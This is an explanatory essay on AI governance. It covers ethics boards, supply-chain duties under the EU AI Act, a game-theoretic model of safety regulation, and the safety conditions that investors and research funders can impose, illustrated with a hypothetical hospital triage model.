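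Research ethics committees are a weak precedent for letting an unelected board accept risk for other people, because the law tells them what to weigh and participants can usually refuse to take part. A patient who arrives by ambulance can't realistically refuse to be ranked, and people who might die in an attack planned with a model's help have never agreed to that risk.

### Interpreting, stopping and escalating

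A middle position is to let boards interpret requirements, stop projects and refer disputes to a higher authority, but not set the tolerable risk. Stopping is the easiest of these powers to justify, because a company can release a wrongly delayed model later but can't recall one once people have downloaded copies. Delay has drawbacks too, particularly when a model is safer than what it would replace, so each order to stop needs a date by which somebody must confirm or lift it.

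Interpreting a limit is harder to separate from setting it. Schuett and colleagues give the example of a board deciding that an easily misused model would violate Google's principle of being "socially beneficial". That principle is so vague that interpreting it amounts to writing a new rule. A limit of 1 per cent on missed patients leaves far less to interpret, but a board could still loosen it by defining a miss narrowly.

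One safeguard would be to let a board apply a stricter reading of a limit on its own authority, but require it to ask whoever set the limit before adopting a more lenient one. This would stop the board from relaxing the rules for the company that pays it, while still letting it respond quickly to a new danger.

An ethics board's charter should let it report a serious dispute directly to a public authority, and confidentiality clauses should not prevent this. Axon's advisers had no regulator with power over the drone project to appeal to, so they could do little except resign. A board should usually tell the company's directors first, but if it can report only to them, it cannot do much when they are the problem.

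The middle position is hard to apply to frontier models because no public authority has set a limit on acceptable risk. Whenever OpenAI's committee lets a release proceed, it accepts some level of risk, whether or not it has the right to. Until a public authority sets a limit, such a committee could at least record what risk it accepted and why, and give that record to regulators. Regulators could then object, and could use the accumulated decisions when they write a limit.

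### When the hospital and the maker disagree

Suppose a public authority requires the triage model to miss no more than 1 per cent of critical patients, and a hospital tests the model on a year of records and compares it with its nurses. The records cover 900 critically ill adults and 100 critically ill children.

| Who ranks the patients | Adults missed | Children missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
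| Nurses | 14 | 1 | 15 |
| Model | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Model for adults, nurses for children | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The maker's board points out that the model misses 0.8 per cent of critical patients overall and nearly halves the number of misses. The hospital's ethics committee objects that it misses 3 per cent of the children, three times as many as the nurses. The board and the committee are interpreting the same limit differently, and they might also disagree about the evidence, because a model with a true miss rate of 1 per cent would miss three or more of 100 children about 8 per cent of the time.

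Who prevails depends on how the hospital plans to use the model. If it plans a clinical trial in which the model decides the order of the queue, its research ethics committee can block the trial, whatever the maker's board thinks. If the hospital has bought the model for ordinary care, that committee usually has no say. Many hospitals also have a clinical ethics committee, but it generally only advises, so the hospital's managers would decide. If the maker's board had been the stricter of the two and had held a veto, it could have withheld the model from every hospital.

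Neither body should decide whether nine fewer missed adults justify two more missed children. Each could still reduce the harm while waiting for the authority to answer. The maker's board could restrict the model to adults, and the hospital's committee could recommend that nurses continue to rank children. Together they would then miss six patients, fewer than either the nurses or the model would miss alone, provided the hospital can safely combine the two rankings into one queue. Both bodies should also send their figures to the authority. It may know how the model performs on children elsewhere, and its answer on whether the limit applies separately to children would cover every hospital that uses the model.

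## How should duties be divided between those who build a model and those who build on it?

The triage company could restrict its model to adults because it controlled the software. It would have less control if it had built its product on someone else's model. Suppose it adapts a general-purpose language model so that the product can read nurses' typed notes. It did not train the language model and cannot see what went into it. A hospital buys the product to rank the patients in its queue, and later starts sending home those ranked lowest.

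Suppose a nurse types "SOB", meaning "shortness of breath", into a triage product built on a language model. The model misreads the abbreviation, the product ranks the patient last, and the hospital sends her home, where she collapses. The model's developer never marketed it for triage. The company that built the product found no such error in its tests, and its instructions covered using the ranking to order the queue, not to discharge patients. The hospital relied on a ranking it had no way to check. Any of the three could have prevented the harm, and each has a plausible reason to blame the others.

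*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a guide for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, cites interviews with 27 AI practitioners. They readily acknowledged harms but thought dealing with them was someone else's job, almost always someone outside their team.

### What each party owes under the AI Act

| Party | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Language model's developer | Document the model and tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do; for the most capable models, also assess and reduce systemic risks |
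| Provider of a high-risk system | Triage company | Manage risks, show that accuracy is appropriate, complete a conformity assessment before sale, monitor the product afterwards |
| Deployer | Hospital | Follow the instructions, oversee and monitor the product, report serious incidents to the provider |

According to the National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, the developer's duties have applied since August 2025, more than two years before the company's duties begin. But only the company has to show that the triage is accurate, and the systemic risks in the EU's code of practice do not include misread abbreviations. On triage accuracy, the Act therefore sets a minimum for the company but requires little more than information from the developer.

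The hospital cannot easily escape its duties by saying it does not understand the software. In its transparency guidelines, the Commission treats the deployer as whoever takes responsibility for the decision to use a system and for how people use it. Jones Walker notes that this does not necessarily require technical control.

### When the duties change hands

*Article 25*, in the European Commission's edition of the Act, lists three ways another party can take over a provider's duties. It can put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modify one, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. A hospital would take the third route if it set up a general-purpose chatbot to rank its patients.

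A different test applies to changes in the language model itself. The law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) describes a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model, above which whoever modifies the model may become the provider of a new one. Training on a few hospitals' records would use far less than that, so the developer would remain responsible for the language model and the company for the product.

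The hardest cases concern substantial modification. A change counts as substantial if the provider did not foresee it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose, according to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE. Suppose the hospital retrains the triage product on its own records. The company would remain the provider if it had planned for such retraining in its assessment. Otherwise, if the retraining affected accuracy, the hospital would probably become the provider and need a new assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broad to make the original assessment, which affects who must do later ones. A company could therefore shift assessment work to its customers by planning for few changes.

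The case of sending patients home is less clear. The hospital has given the ranking a new purpose, but if it has not changed the software, it has arguably not modified the system and may only have broken its duty to follow the instructions. In May 2026 the Commission said it was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle such cases.

If the hospital becomes the provider, the company must help it comply. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about the product's known limitations and the ways it fails, and access for testing. A supplier can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. The triage company could hardly do so, because its product is already high-risk, but the seller of a general-purpose chatbot could. But a line in the terms of service may not be enough.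 Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, a system can still count as high-risk if the seller's marketing or examples promote uses that its terms exclude.

### What has to pass down the chain

The company also needs help from the language model's developer. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a part of it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendments explicitly added AI models to the list of parts. People who publish free open-source tools are exempt, but developers of general-purpose models are not.

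The triage company might ask the developer how often the model misreads clinical abbreviations and request notice before each update. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, argues that a supplier should have to give a provider only the information it needs for a specific duty, and that the provider may ask for more when the supplied part has a greater effect on the system's risk. A language model that reads every patient's notes would justify detailed questions. If an answer would reveal trade secrets, the developer could show the evidence to a trusted third party, which would confirm the relevant point to the company.

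A written agreement is hard to reach when the two firms have no relationship. The triage company may rent the language model through a cloud platform and never deal with its developer. CERRE (2025) calls such platforms influential intermediaries that the Act barely addresses. The problem is worse when an AI agent looks things up online, because a website's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using the site.

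Schnurr proposes that requests for information follow existing contracts, so that the triage company asks the platform and the platform asks the developer. He would limit the duty under the Act to suppliers with a direct contract concerning the high-risk system. This would keep rules for medical software from applying to every web service, but a developer that sold only through platforms would have no direct duty to the triage company. The Act largely leaves open what the developer would owe the platform, and Schnurr wants official guidance on this. Both of his papers appear in a series that received support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, and large suppliers would benefit from a narrow duty.

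### A model of two firms and a regulator

Sharing information does not make either firm invest in safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use game theory to study how a rule for one firm changes what the other does. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it. They move in this order:

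1. The regulator announces a safety floor, which is a minimum level of safety, for the developer, the company or both.
2. The two firms agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the model to a safety level β₀, or walks away.
4. The company adapts the model and brings it to a final level β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀, or walks away.
5. The firms share the revenue. If either has walked away, both get nothing.

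In the simplest version, safety is a single number and customers pay more for a safer product. If *r* is the revenue from each unit of safety, *s* is the developer's share, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ reflect each firm's costs, then:

Developer's profit = *srβ*₁ − *c*₀*β*₀²

Company's profit = (1 − *s*)*rβ*₁ − *c*₁(*β*₁ − *β*₀)²

Because cost rises with the square of the work, a firm that doubles its safety work pays four times as much. Two equally efficient firms therefore pay less in total if each does half the work than if one does all of it.

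The numbers in the table are illustrative and in arbitrary units, not estimates for any real product. The table uses a value of 1 for *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ and an equal split of revenue. The first and last rows match examples in the paper, and the others come from its formulas.

| Safety floor | Developer's safety work | Company's safety work | Final safety | Developer's profit | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
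| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the company | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1 for the company | 0.29 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 for the developer | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1 for the company | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without regulation, the developer does some safety work because the company would otherwise sell a product with a safety level of only 0.25, which would bring in little revenue. Requiring the company to meet a minimum safety level of 0.4 removes this incentive, because the developer can do nothing, let the company reach 0.4 alone and still collect half the revenue at no cost. The company does more safety work than before, but not enough to make up for the work the developer has stopped doing, so final safety falls by a fifth.

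In this illustration, a floor for the company alone lowers safety only if it is between 0.375 and 0.5. A floor below 0.375 changes nothing, because the developer still earns more by investing. A floor above 0.5 must raise safety, because the firms reach only 0.5 without regulation. But a high floor can take away the company's whole profit. At a floor of 1, the developer does just enough to keep the company from withdrawing.

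When both firms face a floor, safety doubles and each earns more than it would without regulation. They could not rely on a promise instead, because once the developer had contributed its 0.5, the company could add only 0.25, raising its own profit from 0.25 to 0.31 and leaving the developer with 0.13. A developer that expected this would not invest so much. An enforceable floor acts as a commitment device because each firm can then count on the other to do its part.

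The floors can also be too high. If the company's floor is always twice the developer's, both firms gain when the developer's floor is between 0.25 and 0.75. If the developer's floor is 1, neither firm makes a profit, and above 1 they abandon the product.

### How far the result applies

Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor for the company alone will backfire under any fixed split that gives both firms a share. The size of the effect depends on how the firms bargain. In the illustration, if they could choose the split with the highest joint profit after learning of a floor of 0.4, they would give the developer just under 40 per cent. Investing would then be slightly more profitable for the developer than waiting, and safety would stay at 0.5. The paper's own example allows such a bargain, and there a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49.

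The result also assumes that the company can make up for any safety work the developer leaves out. A triage company can test for misread abbreviations and correct many of them, but it may not be able to repair a deeper fault in a language model it cannot inspect. It would then have to give up the product, and the developer would lose revenue by neglecting safety. The result also depends on customers paying more for a safer product. If hospitals will not, the developer has no voluntary safety work to withdraw, so a weak floor cannot make matters worse.

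A developer with thousands of customers is unlikely to neglect safety because of a European rule on triage, but it would have more reason to if similar rules covered most of its customers. In one of the paper's examples, three companies adapt the same model, and a minimum safety requirement that applies only to those companies lowers safety in two of the three products.

All this is theoretical, and Laufer writes in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law or favour a particular legal instrument. Still, it raises a reasonable concern about the AI Act, which sets a minimum for triage accuracy but applies it only to the company. A matching minimum for the developer could, without mentioning triage, require tests for errors that affect many products, such as misread abbreviations, and a warning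 before an update changes how the AI model reads them.

### Giving the duty to whoever can fix the problem most cheaply

Economists and lawyers often recommend placing a duty on the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, an idea that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed in 1970. Suppose the language model misreads medical abbreviations. Its developer could correct the error for €500,000, while 200 medical software companies would each spend €20,000 working around it. The companies would spend €4 million in total, so the developer should make the correction. But the developer cannot stop a hospital it has never heard of from sending patients home before a doctor has seen them. The hospital could prevent that cheaply, so the same accident can justify different duties for different parties.

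Brown's guide offers regulators four principles, only some of which involve cost. Transparency means that information about a model should pass down the supply chain and fault reports should pass back up. Incentivisation means asking who has the best reason to act, or could be given one, while keeping the overall cost of repairs low. Efficacy concerns who can act. For instance, if a company can only send queries to a model on the developer's servers, only the developer can change the model. Accountability covers the use and limits of contracts in assigning responsibility.

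These principles fit the triage case well if a regulator applies them to each cause of harm separately. Laufer criticises debates about which single party is best placed to prevent harm, because giving one party a duty can lead another to do less. Brown partly allows for this by accepting that several parties may have to work together, but his guide does not examine how each would respond to the others' duties.

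It is sometimes hard to identify which party could prevent a harm most easily. Schnurr describes a hospital that links AI systems from different suppliers. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set its threshold for raising an alarm on the ward. The first supplier releases a planned update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system has never been tested with the new estimates and may now perform worse, although neither supplier has made a substantial modification. The first supplier could have warned the second if it had known their systems were linked. The hospital could have tested the systems together, but it did not know of the danger.

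Even two parties working on the same case can be hard to distinguish in law. Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration?* reports that 16 arbitral institutions, which administer private dispute resolution, wrote to the Commission in July 2026. They warned that its draft guidelines risked regulating the wrong actors, because an institution administers a case but a separate tribunal decides it.

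To compare costs, a regulator would have to ask the parties, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its own. Brown recommends keeping dated copies of each version of a system, which would at least help investigators find out where a failure began.

The party that can fix a flaw most cheaply may be unable to afford the work. A volunteer who maintains a free software library might be able to fix a flaw in a week, far more cheaply than its thousands of users could, but earn nothing from the library to pay for that time. The Act's exemption for open-source tools spares such people the duty, but leaves the flaw for someone else to find. A better solution is to have someone else pay for the maintainer's work, such as the companies that use the library.

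These objections make the lowest-cost rule a poor way to assign blame after an accident, when a patient would have to work out the costs of firms she has never heard of. The rule is more useful to legislators writing specific duties in advance. Patients and authorities also need one party they can find. In 1916 a New York court held that Buick had to test the parts it bought from suppliers, because the buyer of a car could not. The AI Act gives the triage company a similar role, which is sensible as long as the company can get information and repairs from the developer.

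### What contracts can shift

The parties can agree by contract who pays for a failure, but they usually cannot choose who holds the legal duty. Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) explains that a firm's role depends on the facts and not simply on what the parties agreed. The Act makes an exception for rebranding, so if a hospital sold the triage product under its own name, the contract could leave the provider's duties with the company. Article 25 contains no such exception for a hospital that substantially modifies the product.

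Contracts can shift financial liability more freely than duties, and they often shift it to the weaker firm. Suppose the developer's standard terms limit its liability to one year's fees, which for the triage company are €30,000. If the patient who was sent home won €1 million from the company because of the misread note, the company could recover at most 3 per cent of that from the developer. Brown warns that small firms often have little power to negotiate with large suppliers, as has already been the case with cloud services.

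Little public evidence from 2025 or 2026 shows how contracts between model developers and their customers divide responsibility. The law firm Orrick suggests approaches for both sides, but its advice does not show what companies sign. No public survey seems to record how often developers limit their liability, exclude medical uses or promise notice of updates. A regulator could collect this evidence by asking providers for the written agreements that Article 25 will require.

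*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that European Parliament officials wanted to extend the duty to cooperate to developers of general-purpose models and to punish breaches. The final text of Article 25 of the AI Act names AI models but sets no penalty itself, so any fine depends on other parts of the Act.

Article 25 also lets the AI Office publish model contract terms, which would save small companies legal fees and show them what to ask for. But the terms would be voluntary, and a developer that can already dictate its contracts has little reason to adopt them unless its larger customers insist.

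## What can investors and grant-makers require?

Investors and grant-makers can attach safety conditions to their money, sometimes years before a regulator or an auditor sees the product. An investor can often dictate terms to a small software company, even though the company seldom has that power over the developer of the language model it uses. A young firm with little revenue may have to close within months without funding, and researchers who need a grant are in a similar position.

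### From the first meeting to the stock market

Suppose the triage company wants €5 million from a venture capital firm, which buys stakes in young companies hoping to sell them later at a large profit. Before the deal, the firm carries out due diligence, an investigation of the company's product, finances and legal risks. It can ask how the company tested the model and refuse to invest if the tests included only 30 critical cases. The company can still change its design cheaply at this stage.

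If the investor goes ahead, it can write safety conditions into the contract. The company might promise to report serious incidents to its investors within two days, or to test the model on 2,995 critical cases before launch. Clinicians would charge about €50,000 to label the cases, at ten minutes a case and €100 an hour. The contract can put that sum in a separate budget line so that managers can't spend it on sales. The investor could also hold back half of the €5 million until the model passes. But normally only the parties to the contract can enforce these promises. If a rival is about to launch, the investor can waive the test, and patients won't know that it was a condition.

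Many venture investors also take a seat on the board, which lets them see test results for years and vote on whether to delay a launch or replace the chief executive. However, an investor's director is usually one of several and owes a duty to the company, not to the patients its customers treat. Some companies also limit investors' power over the board. Anthropic, for example, lets a trust elect most of its directors.

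A company that is still losing money will need another round of funding, which gives new investors a chance to add requirements the first ones forgot. They can demand less if sales are strong, because the company can then choose among several offers. The earlier investors want the new ones to pay a high price for shares, so they have a reason to keep quiet about a disappointing test.

Shareholders who own enough of a listed company can propose resolutions for its annual meeting, but in the United States most of these are advisory. By the time a company lists its shares, its product is usually on sale, and each shareholder tends to own a very small part of the company.

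### What venture investors ask about safety

Some investors begin with commercial questions. UT Ventures' *AI Company Due Diligence Framework* (2026), a checklist from a University of Tennessee fund, suggests three for a first 15-minute call. Can the company give a live demonstration using inputs the investor chooses on the spot? What is its profit margin on AI revenue? Who are its three biggest customers, and what do they use the product for every day? A live demonstration might expose a fraud, but it would almost certainly not reveal that a model misses 1 per cent of critical patients.

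Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (December 2025) describes a toolkit that covers more of the risks. It is a set of questions, adapted to a company's sector and stage, that investors can add to their existing due diligence. The questions cover a company's blind spots, its dependence on other firms' models, and how its choice of data and suppliers affects users' trust and its ability to comply with the law. An investor in the triage company might learn that nobody has planned for an update to the underlying language model, but would still have to decide what answer is good enough.

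Investors have also made public promises about what they will ask of companies. In November 2023 Responsible Innovation Labs, a coalition of technology founders and investors, published voluntary commitments for AI startups and the funds that back them. The commitments call for companies to put someone in charge of responsible AI, be open about how they build their systems, forecast risks and benefits, test for safety, and keep improving. Axios' *Commerce boosts new effort on responsible AI for startups* (2023) reports that 35 investors signed at the launch, including General Catalyst and Bain Capital. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler later counted more than 100 signatories, including venture funds and others in the industry. The firm expected signatories to look for detailed testing plans and for red-teaming, in which testers attack a product to find its weaknesses.

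Responsible Innovation Labs' *Overview* calls the protocol behind these commitments an "accountability mechanism", but a signatory that ignores it faces no penalty. The signatories do not appear to have published how many deals they refused or changed because of the protocol. An official at the US Commerce Department, which gave feedback on the draft, described such commitments as first steps that could serve as "a bridge to regulation", according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023).

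A group of 21 investors, most interested in security and defence, went further towards using contracts. Paladin Capital Group's *Investment Principles and Commitments on Trust, Safety, and Security* commits them to ensure that companies test their AI models robustly, guard against misuse and follow industry practice, such as the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency. The investors may write these commitments into a deal's contract or pursue them through the board. But the commitments cover only new deals in which the signatory is the lead investor, and signatories promise only their best efforts "if at all possible". Any contract terms should also let the company choose its own methods. Because of these limits, a signatory could still accept testing that used only 30 test cases.

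### What 56 venture investors said

Reframe Venture, a network that promotes responsible investment, surveyed 56 venture investors in North America, Europe and elsewhere between September 2025 and February 2026. It worked with Project Liberty Institute, which campaigns for people to have more control over their data, and ImpactVC, a network of funds that also pursue social benefits. The researchers also interviewed 30 venture investors and backers of venture funds. Fehlinger (2026) announced the survey results in *Pioneering VC Survey*.

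The table converts three of the main results into numbers of people, assuming everyone answered each question. The last column shows how uncertain each result would be if the 56 were a random sample of all venture investors.

| Finding | Share | People | 95 per cent range for a random sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies with stronger responsible AI practices are more likely to succeed financially | 73% | 41 | 60–83% |
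| The respondent's firm has enough expertise in responsible AI | 27% | 15 | 17–40% |
| The respondent's firm is "good" at assessing AI risk | 14% | 8 | 7–26% |

The sample was not random. The organisers sent the survey to their own communities, and a newsletter from Reframe Venture (2025) invited any venture investor to fill it in. Fifty had done so by then, and the organisers hoped for 100. People who join a network for responsible investment, or take a ten-minute survey about it, are probably more likely than their colleagues to believe that it pays. The 73 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about the industry as a whole. It also measures what investors expect to earn rather than what they have earned.

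The low scores for expertise are more informative. Investors outside these networks are unlikely to be much better prepared, although people who follow the subject closely may judge themselves more harshly. The organisers have an interest in low scores because they offer investors tools and training to fill the gap. But other answers also suggest that investors are poorly prepared. Fewer than half of the respondents included responsible AI in their due diligence at all, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026).

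Oliver Nixon, who led the research, says in ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business* that uncertainty about regulation frustrated investors even more than the cost of complying. Investors were unsure what the rules would require, whom they would cover and when they would begin, which made it hard for firms to commit resources. Their frustration is understandable, since the EU was considering whether to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties during the survey. It also suggests that many investors would find it easier to enforce a clear public rule than to devise their own.

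Pension funds, state investment banks and other institutions supply much of venture firms' money and could demand that the firms check AI risks. About half of the survey's respondents expected the subject to come up when they next raised a fund. But the institutions seem no better equipped than the firms. ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI is top of mind for big institutional LPs* describes an earlier study of 26 large institutions, in which only 19 per cent said they had enough expertise to develop an approach to responsible investment in AI. The institutions tended to rely on venture firms' knowledge, while recognising that they could not properly evaluate those firms.

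Pandian and Dunbar, of the investor network Principles for Responsible Investment, heard anecdotally that some institutional investors avoid pressing venture firms on commercial, social or environmental issues for fear of being shut out of the next fund. If so, the most successful venture firms can ignore their backers for the same reason that the most successful startups can ignore venture firms.

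### Shareholder votes at the largest companies

Shareholders of listed companies have to make their requests in public, so outsiders can see how much support each request gets. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for proposals about AI fell from 21.4 per cent in 2024 to 9.8 per cent in 2025 and 7.6 per cent in 2026, according to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote. The table adds figures from Westcott's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season Review* (2026) and from *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a filing by Investor Advocates for Social Justice, which supported the proposal at Microsoft.

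| Company | What the proposal asked for | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | A report on how well it detects customers' use of its AI and cloud services for human rights abuses | Over 26% in 2025; next vote on 8 December 2026 |
| Amazon | A report on how AI and data centres affect its emissions targets | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 |
| Alphabet | An assessment of the risks of using outside data unethically in AI | 12.4% in 2025, 12.3% in 2026 |
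| Meta | The same assessment | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 |
| Alphabet | Action on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% in 2026 |
| Alphabet | Formal responsibility for AI oversight for the board's audit committee | 3.7% in 2026 |

The results at Alphabet and Meta understate outside investors' support for the proposal on outside data, because the founders hold special shares with ten votes each. They control 52.9 per cent of the votes at Alphabet and 60.8 per cent at Meta. If the founders opposed the proposal and everyone else voted, a sizeable minority of the remaining votes, about 26 per cent at each company, supported it. The founders could have defeated the proposal even if every other shareholder had backed it.

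Most of these proposals asked for a report, and none would have set a limit on risk. Even a request for a report is hard to pass. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that only about 7 per cent of proposals voted on at American companies in 2026, across all subjects, received a majority. Glass Lewis thinks investors are reluctant to overrule a board on AI unless a proposal identifies a clear problem and a sensible solution. The low vote for making Alphabet's audit committee responsible for AI may also reflect worries that audit committees already have too much to do.

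A large minority vote can still embarrass a board into acting, but shareholders are finding it harder to get a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, used to tell companies whether it agreed that they could exclude a shareholder proposal from the ballot. In 2025 Amazon asked to exclude 12, and the SEC agreed on only five. Of the other seven, four went to a vote and three were withdrawn by their sponsors. The SEC largely stopped these reviews in November 2025. In 2026 Amazon left out all seven proposals it objected to, including one on responsible AI. A union-backed investor group urged shareholders to vote against the directors responsible, but Westcott reports that such protests had little effect.

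Shareholders can sue to get a proposal onto the ballot. Westcott counted six such cases in 2026, none of them about AI. Three companies settled early, and federal courts ruled for the shareholder in one case and for the company in two. In September the SEC's chair proposed ending the agency's oversight of the process and leaving it to state officials, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). Microsoft agreed with one activist to keep its existing eligibility rules for a year, but other companies do not have to do the same.

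Investors with larger stakes have had more success in influencing how companies use AI, but not in making it safer. In 2026 the hedge funds Starboard Value and Irenic Capital Management urged TripAdvisor and Snap to deploy AI faster to cut costs. TripAdvisor gave Starboard four of the ten seats on its board. Snap announced that it would lay off 16 per cent of its full-time staff and use more AI.

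### Conditions on research grants

A grant-maker can exclude some kinds of project before anyone applies. The law behind the EU's research programme, for example, bars it from funding human reproductive cloning. Elected politicians agreed that limit, and the officials who award grants only apply it. For eligible projects, the grant-maker can require an ethics review, pay in instalments as researchers reach agreed milestones, and withhold the next payment if they break a condition. A university team developing an early version of the triage model might receive its second year's money only after showing that its data include enough records from children.

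Many funders ask about a project's effects on society. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) examines the rules of funders including the US National Science Foundation and UK Research and Innovation, and finds that applicants have little incentive to mention possible harms because the criteria mostly refer to public benefit and the needs of society. Asking directly about risks may not be enough. When a British funder required nanoscience researchers to submit a list of risks with their applications, most focused on relatively minor ones such as laboratory safety.

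Stanford University has tried a more demanding procedure since 2020. Its Ethics and Society Review is a separate panel that considers the wider harm to society that American research ethics committees have to leave out. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe how it works:

1. Researchers applying for money from Stanford's AI institute submit a short statement with their proposal. It describes the risks to society as a whole, to particular groups and to other countries, and explains how the design of the project will reduce them.
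2. The institute judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends the ones it wants to fund to the panel.
3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They score their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments, and the panel meets to discuss the most worrying cases.
4. The panel either recommends funding or asks the researchers to respond, sometimes more than once.
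5. The institute releases the money after the review, although it keeps the final decision and could overrule the panel.

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for small ones. It asked for responses from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually supported all 41. By November 2024 it had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million, according to Stanford HAI (2024), a letter to the National Science Foundation from scholars involved in the scheme. Bias was a risk in 80 per cent of the institute's projects, and deliberate misuse in 61 per cent.

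One team proposed an algorithm to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to publicise its proper uses and monitor its use, but the panel wanted stronger measures. The team consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and concluded that existing guidance was inadequate. When the team asked the panel for advice, the review's staff developed their own framework for preventing misuse of AI in biomedicine.

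The panel approved other projects on weaker promises. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work recognised that oppressive employers might use them for surveillance. After discussions with the panel, the researchers promised to explain in every paper they published why the privacy protections mattered. The promise might influence other researchers, but it would not bind a company that later sold the sensors.

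### Did the Stanford review change the research?

Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* reports that, in a survey after the first year, 58 per cent of the researchers who responded said the review had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, and the 95 per cent confidence interval is 37 to 77 per cent. All respondents were willing to go through the review again, although 37 per cent of those whom the review panel had not asked for a response would do so only if required.

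Of 16 researchers interviewed, four could name something the review had led them to change, and two of them described significant changes. One engineering team reconsidered its main research question and put privacy at the centre. Six others expected the review to shape their projects later. Five reported no change, and one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. That answer supports reviewing projects early, since even the grant application stage can be too late to change the data.

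The panel also raised issues that researchers had missed in 26 of the 35 small projects. But some researchers complained that the panel did not tell them how serious each problem was, or whether the benefits outweighed it. They were asking for something close to a risk acceptance criterion, which the panel did not have.

Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge the limits of this evidence. They did not measure how researchers thought about ethics beforehand, they had no comparison group, and a few researchers had applied partly because of the review. The people who designed the scheme also helped to evaluate it, although outsiders conducted the interviews. The main limit is that the study measured whether researchers thought they had changed their plans, and nobody has shown that the resulting technology harmed fewer people.

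The EU reviews the ethics of research on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the procedure in the programme, which ran from 2014 to 2020. Every applicant filled in an ethics checklist, and those who declared an issue had to explain it in an annex. Scientific reviewers chose the best proposals, which then all went through an ethics review. In one part of the programme, staff first set aside proposals that raised no obvious issue. Two or more independent experts screened the rest, and serious or complex cases went on to a fuller assessment.

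The current programme, Horizon Europe, keeps these basic steps and asks applicants to declare whether they will develop or use AI. Its grant agreements make the ethics requirements binding, and the funder can reduce a grant if researchers break them. The EU therefore has more control over researchers than Stanford's panel, which loses its main power when the institute releases the money, although the panel planned to follow up through annual reports. The EU's reviewers also come from outside the applicant's institution, whereas Stanford's professors judge their own colleagues. Stanford's advantage is that every applicant must write about harm to society and may then discuss it with the panel, while a checklist is easier to complete without much thought.

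Neither system covers research that someone else pays for. Bernstein and colleagues cite this in defence of academic freedom, since a researcher who objects to the review can seek money elsewhere, but so can a researcher with a dangerous project. Researchers would have fewer alternatives if a larger public funder required such a review. In 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF) asked for advice on building ethical and safety considerations into its own reviews. The Stanford scholars suggested adding a question about potential harm alongside the existing question about benefits to society.

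### Should funders write the requirements themselves?

The main argument for letting funders set safety requirements is that they can do so early. The triage company might choose its training data three years before an assessor sees the model. If its first investor insists on records from children's hospitals, the company can include them from the start. If a market surveillance authority finds the gap after launch, the company has to collect new data and retrain, and the model may already have missed some sick children.

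An investor's financial interest in safety is limited to the money the investor could lose. Suppose the triage company is worth €10 million, and a serious fault would bankrupt it and do €30 million of harm to patients. An extra test would cost €200,000 and reduce the chance of that fault by one percentage point. The test would spare patients an expected €300,000 of harm but save the company's owners only €100,000, so owners who cared only about returns would refuse to pay for it. Insurance or the threat of losing customers could narrow this gap. Nixon reports that large companies increasingly demand reliable AI from their suppliers, which makes safety more profitable. But patients don't buy the triage model, and the hospitals that do may not notice a fault that affects few patients.

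Competition between investors makes it harder for strict ones to impose their requirements. If each interested investor independently has an 80 per cent chance of insisting on the larger test, a company with two interested investors has a 36 per cent chance of finding at least one that doesn't insist. With ten, the chance is 89 per cent (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The lenient investor might offer a lower price, but a company in a hurry could accept it.

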